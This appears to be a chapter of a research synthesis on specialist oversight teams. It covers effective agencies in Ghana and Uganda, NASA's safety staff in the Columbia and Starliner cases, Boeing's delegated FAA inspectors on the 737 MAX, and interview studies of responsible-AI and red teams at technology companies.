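The sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell studied effective groups within larger organisations. *Patchwork Leviathan*, the title of both a 2017 article and a 2020 book, describes four in Ghana: the central bank's monetary policy research group, a research group in the Ministry of Finance, the commercial courts and a branch of the National Communications Authority. These resemble specialist teams more closely than a national tax agency does, especially the two research groups, which supplied analysis for other people's decisions.

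In McDonnell's account, an effective agency begins to form through recruitment. Every weak state employs some careful and committed officials, but they are usually scattered. Clustering enough of them in one office lets them work with people who share their standards.

Kremer's rule of multiplying qualities shows why putting good officials together could matter. Suppose a ministry has ten offices of ten people, and each piece of work passes through everyone in the office. Ten of the ministry's officials have a quality of 0.95 and the other 90 have a quality of 0.8. With one good official in each office, every office produces 0.128 of its potential. If all ten good officials work in the same office, that office produces 0.599 of its potential and each of the others produces 0.107. The ministry's total output rises by 23 percent, but output in the other nine offices falls by about 16 percent.

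In this invented ministry, the same transfers produce both a pocket of effectiveness and displacement. Whether they are worthwhile depends on what the nine weaker offices do. If those offices maintain bridges, the ministry could gain a very good research group, but more bridges could collapse.

Daily practice then strengthens the difference. Officials who work among punctual colleagues come to take deadlines seriously, and newcomers learn to do the same by watching them. A good reputation attracts similar applicants, while people who dislike the pace have a reason to leave. Researchers who visit later will struggle to tell how much the office changed its staff and how much it chose them well. They would need to know how the same people worked before they joined.

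These offices also duplicated skills on purpose, unlike the bureaucracy in the German sociologist Max Weber's classic description, where each official has a specialised job. Duplication is useful in a weak state because a minister may call an expert away without warning, or a donor may hire the expert permanently. If each expert is unavailable one day in five, a task that only one person can do stops on 20 percent of days. If two people can do it and their absences are unrelated, it stops on 4 percent of days, and with three people, on less than 1 percent. The second expert stands in for the first, which avoids some of the trouble with Sagan's extra guards, who were all supposed to be on duty together.

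The group also needs someone to protect it from outside pressure. It still depends on ordinary offices for money, information and approvals, and powerful people may want favours from it. A manager who deals with those demands gives everyone else time to work. This protection can fail if only one manager has the necessary contacts, even if more than one person in the group has each technical skill.

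McDonnell compared these groups with weaker parts of the Ghanaian state, and with agencies in other countries and periods, such as early twentieth-century China. The comparison within Ghana is especially useful because offices under the same president and laws performed very differently, so national politics cannot be the whole explanation. Politicians may, however, have cared more about the effective offices, because a government that wants to borrow abroad needs credible figures on inflation and public spending, and business disputes and radio frequencies matter to investors.

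### The same agencies in five countries

Hickey thought that researchers had treated good agencies as cut off from politics, and set up a project to compare them across different political systems. It began with Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia, and later added Kenya. These countries had different political settlements, which are roughly the ways powerful groups share power and agree not to fight over it. Power is much more concentrated in Rwanda, for example, than in Ghana, where two parties regularly alternate in government.

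In the first four countries, the researchers asked experts which public bodies performed well. The experts mainly named finance ministries, central banks and revenue authorities, and the researchers then studied up to four organisations in each country in depth. Matching agencies this way helps separate two of Leonard's explanations. Central banks in different countries do similar work, so differences between them are more likely to come from politics. Differences between a central bank and a finance ministry in the same country must have another source, because both operate in the same political system.

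The surveys may have led the project to favour agencies that were easily visible to experts. Economists and donors deal with a central bank all the time, but may never hear of an excellent regional water office. An agency can also keep a good reputation for several years after its performance declines.

Hickey's central claim, in a 2023 book on the five countries, is that the interests of ruling elites largely decide which agencies survive. Rulers may protect an agency because their survival in office depends on it, because they make money from the sector it manages, or for personal reasons. Successive governments of different parties protected Ghana's Cocoa Board because cocoa is one of the country's main sources of foreign currency. In Uganda, where the president and many ministers own cattle, the dairy industry has received more government attention than fishing, which contributed 7 to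 8 percent of national income.

Rulers do not reliably support an agency just because they own part of the industry it oversees. A minister who owns a dairy herd, for example, may want the agency to have good vets but not want them to inspect the herd's milk. Hickey also cites studies of industrial policy in which agencies had less freedom and performed worse where political elites had direct financial interests.

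*Political Settlement Dynamics and the Emergence and Decline of Bureaucratic Pockets* traces the performance of Ghana's finance ministry, central bank and revenue authority under the country's various political settlements in recent decades. It concludes that effective agencies can emerge under any kind of settlement but are more likely to last where power is concentrated. A possible explanation is that rulers who expect to stay in office for many years can wait for the benefits of a good agency, while those who may lose the next election need jobs and money for supporters now.

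Only five countries took part, and they differ in much besides the concentration of power. Following agencies over time within each country helps, because the country's history and geography stay the same while its politics change. But a change of government usually brings new ministers, budgets and economic conditions all at once.

### The rise and decline of Uganda's central bank

The Bank of Uganda, the country's central bank, became independent in 1993 and performed well through most of the 1990s and 2000s. Hickey and Matsiko, in *The politics of central banking in Uganda*, attribute this to protection by political leaders who shared its aims, strong governors and generous support from international financial institutions. By then researchers commonly counted an agency as a lasting success if it had stayed effective for about ten years. The Bank easily met that standard, and researchers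 whose study ended in 2009 would have presented it as a model.

The Bank of Uganda's performance dropped sharply from 2010. President Yoweri Museveni's hold on power had become less secure and more dependent on personal loyalties, and politicians gained control of the Bank around the 2011 election. Inflation rose steeply. Central bank officials soon brought it down, but with interest rates so high that they damaged economic growth. Before the 2016 election, the Bank's leaders were still fighting to win back their independence.

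Banking supervision, the Bank's other main job, also suffered. This is oversight in a strict sense, since supervisors check whether commercial banks are sound and intervene when they are not. Official investigations into three controversial bank closures between 2012 and 2016 found that the Bank had mishandled them and that some of its officials had colluded. Hickey and Matsiko blame a leadership crisis within the Bank and say political interference most likely contributed.

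The Bank controlled inflation faster than it fixed its supervision. One possible reason is that everyone can see prices rising, while few people know how officials are treating a failing bank. If so, an agency under pressure may protect its visible work first and let its oversight deteriorate.

Legal independence and foreign support limited the damage but could not stop the Bank's decline. Both had helped the Bank during its good years, when its political leaders also wanted low inflation. The law's hardest test came when an election gave those leaders a reason to favour other goals.

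### Good leadership or political protection?

The Bank of Uganda's history helps separate the two explanations because the same governor served through a change in its politics. Emmanuel Tumusiime-Mutebile held the post from 2001 until 2022, through much of the good period and the decline. This favours the political explanation but doesn't settle the matter, since a governor can lose energy or authority over two decades, and the leadership crisis may have had separate causes.

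Executive agencies are public bodies that governments separate from their ministries and give some freedom over money and staff. Britain and international donors promoted them widely from the 1990s. They provide a broader test because governments often created them in batches under a general reform programme, so researchers could study more than the successes. Roll's review found that their performance often rose at first and then fell. Working procedures and staff commitment improved, but there was little evidence of better public services.

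Many of these agencies had better pay, new managers and legal autonomy, but lacked a patron who wanted them to succeed. Governments had created some of them to avoid privatisation or to move spending off the official budget, and senior officials had hoped for higher salaries. In Tanzania, ministries set the agencies no targets but kept control of important staffing decisions, so the agencies had no real freedom and nobody held them to account. Their decline suggests that good internal arrangements seldom last without political support, although some agencies may also have been badly managed from the start.

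The offices McDonnell studied are evidence for the opposite view. If two divisions of a ministry have the same minister and only one works well, the difference probably comes from something inside the divisions. This inference would be stronger if researchers could show that the minister cared equally about both.

It is difficult to tell whether political interest helped an agency succeed, because researchers often judge that interest after they know how the agency performed. They choose a good agency, look for a powerful supporter and usually find one, since most agencies have some contact with powerful people. A better study would first record signs of political interest, such as how often the president met the director or whether the agency received its full budget on time. It would then follow every agency, including those with strong supporters and poor results.

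Unexpected departures would also help separate political explanations from those based on leadership. If an agency's performance depends on its patron, it should decline within a few years of the patron's sudden death, even if the director stays. If it depends on the director, it should decline within a few years of the director's death, even if the patron stays. Researchers could also follow managers who move from a good agency to a mediocre one, and see whether the new agency improves and the old one declines.

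The two explanations may apply to different stages. A patron gives an office the freedom to choose its staff and refuse favours, and managers determine what it does with that freedom. Leonard thinks internal strengths can keep an office going for a limited time in hostile surroundings. An office with committed staff and duplicated skills might therefore survive long enough after losing one patron to find another.

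### Three ways good practice might spread

Roll describes three ways an effective agency could improve the rest of a government, and examines each against research on executive agencies and pockets of effectiveness. Roll's answer to whether such agencies can transform the public sector is a "qualified no".

The demonstration effect occurs when people notice that one agency gives good service and demand the same from others, or when a president sees the political benefits and orders other agencies to copy it. Roll doubts that either happens often in Africa. Politicians usually want only a few jobs done well. Many citizens have learned to expect nothing from the state and are too busy earning a living to campaign for better services. South Africa is an exception, with frequent protests over public services before elections.

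Good practices can spread by contagion when civil servants see another office succeeding under the same conditions and want to match it. Roll thinks resentment is more likely. Effective agencies often pay higher salaries, recruit their leaders from outside and receive praise from journalists and diplomats. Officials elsewhere regard this as unfair and may refuse to cooperate. Senior officials who rose through connections also have a reason not to copy an agency that promotes people on merit.

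These agencies tend to attract the most reform-minded officials from the ministries, which leaves fewer people there able or willing to imitate them and makes their practices even less likely to spread. Statistical studies have looked for the same displacement among countries with many donors. Roll reports the displacement as a tendency and does not measure how many officials left or how the work of their old offices changed.

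In the third model, which Roll calls the seed effect, staff leave an effective agency and take its habits with them. But few have much reason to join an ordinary ministry, where the pay and working conditions are worse. Some may also be unable to join one after a change of government, because people associate them with the old president. Other effective agencies, donors and politics are more attractive. Dora Akunyili, who had run Nigeria's food and drug regulator, became a minister and then lost an election for the senate. Nuhu Ribadu, who had run the country's financial crimes commission, stood for president and lost.

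Britain's experience suggests that effective agencies can fail to improve the rest of government in rich countries too. Its Next Steps programme moved many government functions into executive agencies. Colin Talbot, a public management scholar whose work Roll reviews, concluded that the agencies managed their own functions better but did not improve management elsewhere in government, especially in the departments they had come from.

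Research on spillover is limited, and much of Roll's case rests on what officials and citizens could be expected to do. Few researchers measured ministries before and after an effective agency appeared beside them, so small improvements in record-keeping or punctuality could have gone unnoticed. The evidence against a rapid transformation is much stronger, because observers would probably have seen one.

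Hickey has suggested that core ministries may be an exception. A food and drug regulator has little contact with the education ministry, but a finance ministry deals with every part of government. It can demand proper accounts before it releases money, which gives it both coverage and a form of blocking power over other ministries. An improvement in the accounts would come from that authority and would not depend on the other ministries admiring or imitating another agency.

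Researchers could test this by comparing spending ministries that depend heavily on the finance ministry's approval with public bodies that raise their own revenue. If the exception is real, the dependent ministries should improve more when the finance ministry improves. But they might improve only their paperwork and spend the money as before, so the comparison would have to include the roads and schools the money was meant to pay for.

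Roll allows another exception where rulers themselves want wider reform. In some East Asian countries, leaders created a few capable agencies to speed up economic growth and left other parts of the state open to corruption to pacify potential opponents. The reforms later spread, often over decades. The leaders faced serious threats and believed that growth would keep them in power. In Roll's account, the agencies were useful starting points, but the leaders made the political decision to extend reform.

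### What patrons use effective agencies for

An agency can be effective at something harmful. Angola's respected oil technocrats helped to finance a predatory government, and Leonard points out that some governments are competent at repression. The usual definition of a pocket of effectiveness is meant to exclude such cases by requiring that the agency serve some conception of the public good. It doesn't settle whether an agency qualifies if it does honest work but its patron misuses the proceeds.

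Hickey acknowledges that effective agencies and authoritarian government seem to go together, as in Brazil under Vargas and more recently in Ethiopia and Rwanda. This makes the objection more serious, because donors who support the agencies most likely to last may end up helping rulers who are hard to remove. Timing may partly explain the link, since other historical research finds that reform is slowest where competitive elections arrive before a capable civil service.

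Roll argues that these agencies deserve support for what they achieve themselves. Nigeria's food and drug regulator probably saved several thousand lives by finding and banning counterfeit medicines. It also earned enough trust for neighbouring countries to lift a ban on drugs from Nigeria. People who would otherwise have taken fake medicine benefited whether or not any other ministry improved.

The regulator could deliver those benefits without investigating its own patron. It inspected importers and manufacturers, the anti-trafficking agency pursued criminal gangs, and revenue authorities examine taxpayers. A team that checks its host's decisions asks more of its patron, because the patron may have made some of them. The Bank of Uganda came closest to this position before an election, when sound monetary policy required it to resist the government, and its protection failed at that point.

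## Accident investigations at NASA and Boeing

Safety staff at NASA, the American space agency, had to question the managers who paid for their work. At the planemaker Boeing, some engineers judged their own employer's designs on behalf of the government. Fatal accidents followed at both organisations, and official inquiries examined them.

### What investigators can and cannot see

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) drew on more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews. Investigators could establish who knew about the damage to the shuttle, whom they told and who ended the discussion, and could sometimes time these events to the minute.

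The Board argued that many inquiries stop at the part that broke and the person closest to it, so the organisation replaces both and thinks it has solved the problem. The Board therefore also examined NASA's history, budgets and reporting lines. But many large organisations have tight budgets and confusing reporting lines, so investigators who look for them after an accident will probably find them. To show that these conditions cause accidents, investigators would also need to study organisations that had the same conditions but no accident.

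Insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and all of them had landed safely. If the foam had hit a sturdier part of Columbia, the shuttle would have landed normally after the same meetings, and nobody would have investigated them. Suppose managers refuse a request from worried engineers on each of 50 flights, and one of those flights ends in disaster. An inquiry can explain that refusal in detail, but it cannot show how many of the other 49 requests were unnecessary.

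### Three requests for a picture

A large piece of foam broke off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck Columbia's left wing. Analysts reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the next day. It was the largest they had seen, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The analysts' chair asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to get military pictures of the wing in orbit. NASA and its contractors also formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage.

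On the sixth day of the flight, a contractor's manager telephoned to pass on the team's interest in pictures. The team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed a formal request to managers in the engineering directorate, which was outside the shuttle programme. The team chose this route partly because the managers running the flight had given it little direction. Because of the route, those managers saw the request as something engineers would like to have and did not treat it as urgent.

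By the next morning, Hale and another manager had contacted the military about getting pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for them. They said no, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said publicly that she had not known it wanted pictures. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures could be.

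A contractor's manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", a phrase most members could not explain. The team needed pictures to find out how serious the damage was, but had to show that the damage was serious before it could get them. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

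The team's own analysis was also flawed. It used a computer model called Crater, and the foam was 400 times larger than the standard debris in the model's database. The analysts were new to the job and did not consult more experienced colleagues in California. Crater predicted that the foam could have penetrated the shuttle's heat protection, but the team discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. On the ninth day, the team told managers that its analysis did not show a threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. The briefing took 40 minutes, and Ham's team received a three-minute version without the charts.

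Managers accepted the team's conclusion but ignored the uncertainty and the request for better evidence. Counting accepted conclusions would therefore be a misleading way to measure the team's influence.

According to one person's notes, Ham also said that nothing could be done about any damage the pictures revealed. After the accident, the Board asked NASA to check, and NASA found that it could have prepared another shuttle, Atlantis, by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests, and that Columbia's crew could have survived in orbit until the 15th. The Board thought a rescue was conceivable if managers had confirmed the damage before the seventh day. The film analysts' request on the second day left time for that, but the Debris Assessment Team's request on the sixth left almost none. A rescue would also have exposed the Atlantis crew to the same risk from foam.

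### Why the safety staff stayed silent

Safety representatives attended meetings of the Debris Assessment Team and of the managers running the flight, but challenged neither group. An official in NASA's headquarters safety office raised the question of getting pictures with two colleagues. One had heard that the foam strike was within past experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, left the decision to the shuttle's managers.

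The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the safety organisation's lack of independent funding and expertise. The shuttle programme paid for its safety services, so its budget affected how much checking it received. Safety staff could not carry out detailed analyses themselves, so in meetings they could either approve the engineers' work or argue with people who almost always had more information. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. That official ran headquarters' safety review before each launch while also advising the programme under review.

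Pay cannot fully explain the silence at NASA, although auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once factories stopped choosing and paying them. O'Connor worked at headquarters, outside the shuttle programme, and Rocha worked in the engineering directorate, but both deferred to the programme. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they spoke up. Independent funding would not necessarily have removed that fear.

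NASA had received similar criticism for 17 years. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Congress's auditors found in 1990 that safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their funding from the activities they checked. In 2002, a task force suggested that an independent safety body should hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch. Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling fits this history, but NASA may also have thought that managers close to the work should control its safety.

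### An authority with its own budget

The Board looked for better arrangements in organisations with strong safety records. The US Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In its reactor and submarine programmes, the people responsible for cost and schedule did not control the safety requirements. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, independently checked the Air Force's rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones.

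These comparisons show that organisations with independent checking can get good results, but they don't show how much the checking contributed, especially as the Board had picked organisations with good records. The Air Force may also have used more proven rockets than commercial customers did.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The Board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct control over the shuttle's safety staff.

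NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. Its engineers have their own budget and can test or analyse a problem for any part of the agency. The technical authority was meant to provide blocking power, while the centre provided analysis that was independent of the programme with the problem. Such a centre could have helped with Columbia by checking how the team used Crater, if somebody had asked in time.

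Early reviews provided little evidence of how well these remedies worked. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. The Board had asked only for a detailed plan for the technical authority by that deadline. The shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam.

A disagreement in June 2006 provides better evidence about the authority of independent specialists. O'Connor and NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against the next launch because foam could still break off the tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight landed safely, but that does not prove Griffin right, since even a launch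 with a one in ten chance of disaster would usually end well.

The same safety chief had deferred to the programme in 2003 and formally opposed it in 2006. The reforms may have helped, but the memory of seven deaths may have too, and by 2006 NASA knew that foam could destroy a shuttle. The specialists could now make the agency's head confront their objection and take responsibility for rejecting it, but they still could not stop the launch.

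### How NASA heard outside engineers on Starliner

NASA faced another dispute about a damaged spacecraft in 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June for a stay of about eight days. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time it could not move forward. NASA eventually sent it home empty, and the astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

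An independent team interviewed 66 people about the decisions behind the flight, and NASA published its findings in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some interviewees thought NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. The Columbia engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof 21 years earlier. Interviewees also said managers presented the data too optimistically, and one interviewee said that arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

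Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut* reports that people outside Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, felt especially excluded. They also raised concerns about access to data. This group would include independent engineers and safety staff, as well as others with no formal duty to check the programme. The complaint is therefore evidence that outsiders found it hard to be heard, but it does not show how managers treated the Engineering and Safety Center in particular. Roulette of Reuters quotes an official who said the teams had no clear way to resolve their disagreements.

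*Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that NASA's outside safety panel thought the agency should have declared a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after the capsule docked. NASA had used the close-call label for Starliner's troubled first test flight, which carried no crew. A declaration would have put the safety office in charge of the investigation. Partly because there was none, the panel found, people were unsure for a long time who owned the risk and who could make decisions. Even an independent office with money and authority can be left out if managers decide whether an event is serious enough to involve it.

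The cautious side still won the argument over the astronauts' return. Another thruster failed as the empty capsule came home, leaving no backup for one direction of movement. If the last thruster for that direction had also failed, a crew on board would have died. NASA had more time than in 2003, and ground tests helped it understand the fault. It also had another company's capsule available, which made caution easier than it had been for Columbia.

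The sceptics had less success before the launch. NASA accepted the thruster risk even though thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights. The investigators blamed NASA's desire to have two successful suppliers and its hands-off approach, which had left it knowing too little about the capsule. NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not used its contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator data, and that staff shortages could further weaken its oversight. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that NASA now intends to oversee contractors more closely and rebuild its own engineering workforce. NASA had done the opposite with the shuttle in the 1990s.

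### Boeing's inspectors for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner in the United States, but it has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some manufacturers to do part of the work. Boeing's unit for this work, which began in 2009, had about 1,500 members when the company was developing the 737 MAX. The FAA office that supervised the unit had fewer than 50 staff.

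Unit members, also called authorised representatives, examine designs and test results and can approve them for the government. Previously, the FAA appointed each representative. Under the new system, Boeing chose them and the FAA supervised the unit as a whole. Boeing also continued to pay and promote them. They knew the design far better than a visiting inspector could, but a finding that delayed the aircraft could hurt their employer and perhaps their own careers.

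Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, summarises a congressional inquiry that blamed failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and serious errors by the FAA. The full report is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, so its judgements about blame deserve more caution than the documents it reproduces.

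In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, while federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing did not tell the FAA, and that the committee acknowledged no rule required it to. In several other cases, authorised representatives failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. One raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 but did not take them to the FAA, and the company made no adequate change to the design.

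That representative had found a problem but reported it to the employer instead of the regulator. The FAA could not overrule Boeing because it did not know about the problem. Like the subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model, the representatives controlled what their formal superior learned.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also obtained a survey Boeing conducted of its authorised representatives in late 2016. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey preceded the crashes, so hindsight could not have influenced the answers. But it did not measure how often pressure changed a decision, and people who felt under pressure may have been more or less likely than others to reply.

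Protecting specialists better would not have been enough by itself. The committee described two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers, who were government employees. One concerned the protection of the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, and the other concerned lightning protection on the larger 787.

### Changes at Boeing since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that required the FAA to approve individual unit members at makers of large airliners and allowed the agency to fine companies that interfered with their work. The law also set up an expert panel to examine how these companies managed safety and treated their delegated staff.

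The panel reported in February 2024 and made 53 recommendations. It found that Boeing's senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with its members or retaliate against them. But the panel thought retaliation was still possible, especially through salaries and the rankings that decided who would be laid off first.

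Later events suggest that the pressure continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet a delivery schedule, even though the member had concluded that the aircraft did not meet the required standards. This case came to light without a crash, but one case cannot show how common such pressure was.

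### Power without independence

The table compares NASA's safety staff during Columbia's last flight with Boeing's authorised representatives during the development of the MAX.

| | NASA's shuttle safety staff | Boeing's authorised representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Attended the main meetings but could do little analysis of their own | Worked inside the company, though some important information never reached the FAA |
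| Uptake | Made no objection for managers to accept or reject | At least one raised a concern that led to no adequate design change |
| Blocking power | Headquarters' safety office signed off launches, but safety staff did not control decisions in flight | Could withhold approval on the government's behalf |
| Pay and careers | Depended largely on money from the shuttle programme | Set by Boeing |

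Boeing's representatives had more formal power than NASA's safety staff, but some did not use it when it mattered, plausibly because they depended on Boeing. The accident record cannot confirm that explanation, because a representative who thought the design was safe would also have approved it. Independence without the final say has limits too. In 2006, O'Connor and Scolese were independent of the shuttle programme, but Griffin could still overrule them.

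The FAA has since made a better comparison possible. It had stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that declare each finished 737 MAX and 787 safe to fly. In September 2025 it restored part of that power, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Researchers could compare how many faults each side finds before delivery and how many the airlines find afterwards. If Boeing's inspectors found fewer faults and airlines then found more, that would suggest the inspectors were letting problems through. The comparison would be valid only if Boeing could not save its most troublesome aircraft for its own weeks.

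## Interviews and internal documents from technology companies

Technology companies rarely face inquiries like those into Columbia and the 737 MAX, so most of what outsiders know about their specialist teams comes from interviews with staff and leaked documents. Many of these teams work on what companies call responsible AI, which means making AI systems fair, safe and accountable.

### Professional roles and limited support

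Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, the largest collection of this evidence. Most were based on interviews, and 28 included surveys. Researchers studied practitioners during their ordinary work in only three, so the evidence consists mostly of people's descriptions of their own jobs.

Before 2023, most studies found that responsible AI work was improvised. Developers found biased results by chance, or began looking for them after a public complaint. Later studies describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and, at some companies, performance targets that include documenting how models behave. Most of these studies interviewed different people, so differences in who took part could explain some of the change. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but that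 does not show that companies acted on more findings.

Employers' support for responsible AI teams has lagged behind improvements in the teams' tools. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams were short of staff and often had to fit their checks into deadlines and budgets set by product developers. Leaders tended to push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking, and startups had even less time for reviews than large companies. A team in this position may still find few faults, even with better tools than it had in 2019, because it has a week for an evaluation that needs a month.

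The figure of 120 studies does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect this work, because some studies may have interviewed staff at the same companies and researchers often ask directly about obstacles. The studies also cover a narrow part of the industry. Of these, 130 included people in the United States and only nine included people in Asia. Most concern older kinds of AI, and the review calls for research inside the companies that build the most capable models.

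Practitioners told researchers that they won support by promising to make the work easier, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, or warning about regulation. Warnings about regulation worked especially well in companies that already had strong legal departments. According to several studies in the review, appeals to profit can reduce responsible AI to a branding exercise. A team that has justified its budget by promising profit may also struggle to defend a finding that would cost the company money.

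### Ethics staff who had to rely on persuasion

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees described the industry before many of the newer roles existed. Colleagues were generally friendly, but ethics staff could not require changes and had to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and money. Managers resisted recommendations that threatened to delay a launch. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product instead. Recommendations did better when product teams asked for them early in the design, but many teams asked only after they had trained the model.

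An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged said that, to justify slowing the spread of content, the intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. The intern never saw evidence that strong, partly because the company's data systems were not set up to produce it. NASA engineers faced a similar demand for proof when they asked for pictures of the space shuttle Columbia's wing.

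Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months. A specialist who depends on personal contacts can lose most of their influence in a reorganisation, even if nobody intended to weaken the team.

Objecting could also be personally risky. One man had started his previous employer's work on AI ethics but left because he expected to have to become a whistle-blower one day, with nothing to protect him. Interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to face this pressure. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

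These teams also had limited coverage. A director at one large company, who did not work on ethics, had never consulted its fairness team and said that small teams could not possibly audit every product. The director also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Ethics staff sometimes gave up on product teams that were indifferent or hostile and concentrated on those that welcomed them. This saves effort but may direct checks away from the teams that most need them. If a company had five welcoming teams that each made two serious mistakes a year and five hostile teams that each made six, specialists who worked only with the welcoming teams would cover half the teams but only a quarter of the mistakes.

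Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could have biased the findings in either direction, since people with a grievance may be keen to talk while those under the most pressure may be too frightened. The researchers also told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, which probably led participants to describe more failures than successes.

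### Testers under pressure to let the defenders win

A red team attacks an AI model to find its faults before the public does, while a blue team defends it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. Five were university researchers, and most of the others worked for technology companies. Eleven interviewees said red teams usually started work after developers had built the software, when correcting a basic design fault would be expensive.

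A red team testing a weather prediction system found a way in and paused the sensors that supplied its data. Managers were at first amused by the team's fake disaster reports and thought they might be useful for publicity, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The testers switched off the features they had used, but the defenders could not repair the underlying weakness. In another exercise, a tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defending blue team ought to win.

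In the weather case, managers responded to a finding by restricting the test. Someone who later read only the final results might think the system had become safer. The researchers did not interview the managers, who may have had a better reason than the tester knew, such as a risk to a working forecast service. Both testers worked for outside firms hired to examine other organisations' systems, much the same position as the auditors that Gujarat's factories chose and paid, so their experience is weaker evidence about permanent teams inside a company.

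Some red teams also had little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers who worked closely with a model's developers could lose some independence of mind. One tester said that testers who knew how the developers had trained the model looked for the faults the developers expected. Training more insiders would not remove that shared blind spot.

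External rules could further narrow what red teams looked for. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive words, a method that would miss harmful answers containing none of them. An engineer at a shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on safety, because regulators would concentrate on the worst. But external standards could strengthen a red team. A tester of a virtual clothing app said that early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, so the company could not ignore them.

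### Product managers who trusted other teams to check

Ethics staff often see product managers as the people who decide whether to act on a warning. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. All of them used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in their work or products.

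Some of the managers had done little about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. This was most common in large organisations with many specialised teams. One manager described the number of teams and approvals before a launch and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Managers also looked to their own superiors for ethical decisions, so ethics staff could be waiting for a product manager to act while the manager assumed that the ethics staff, or someone more senior, already had.

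These interviews are the most direct evidence of displacement from inside technology companies, because the managers gave other teams as their reason for not acting. But Smith and colleagues did not compare companies with and without specialist teams, so the interviews do not show that the managers would have checked more carefully if those teams had not existed. The managers also said that their employers rewarded them for releasing products, so they might have skipped the checks anyway. Smith and colleagues do not say how many of the 25 interviewees were relying on other teams.

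Leaving the checking to specialists can also be sensible. If a capable team reviews every product and the company acts on its findings, a product manager who repeats the review may add little. This becomes risky when managers overestimate how many products the team reviews. In a company like the one whose director had never consulted the fairness team, a manager who relied on that team to check everything would leave most products unchecked.

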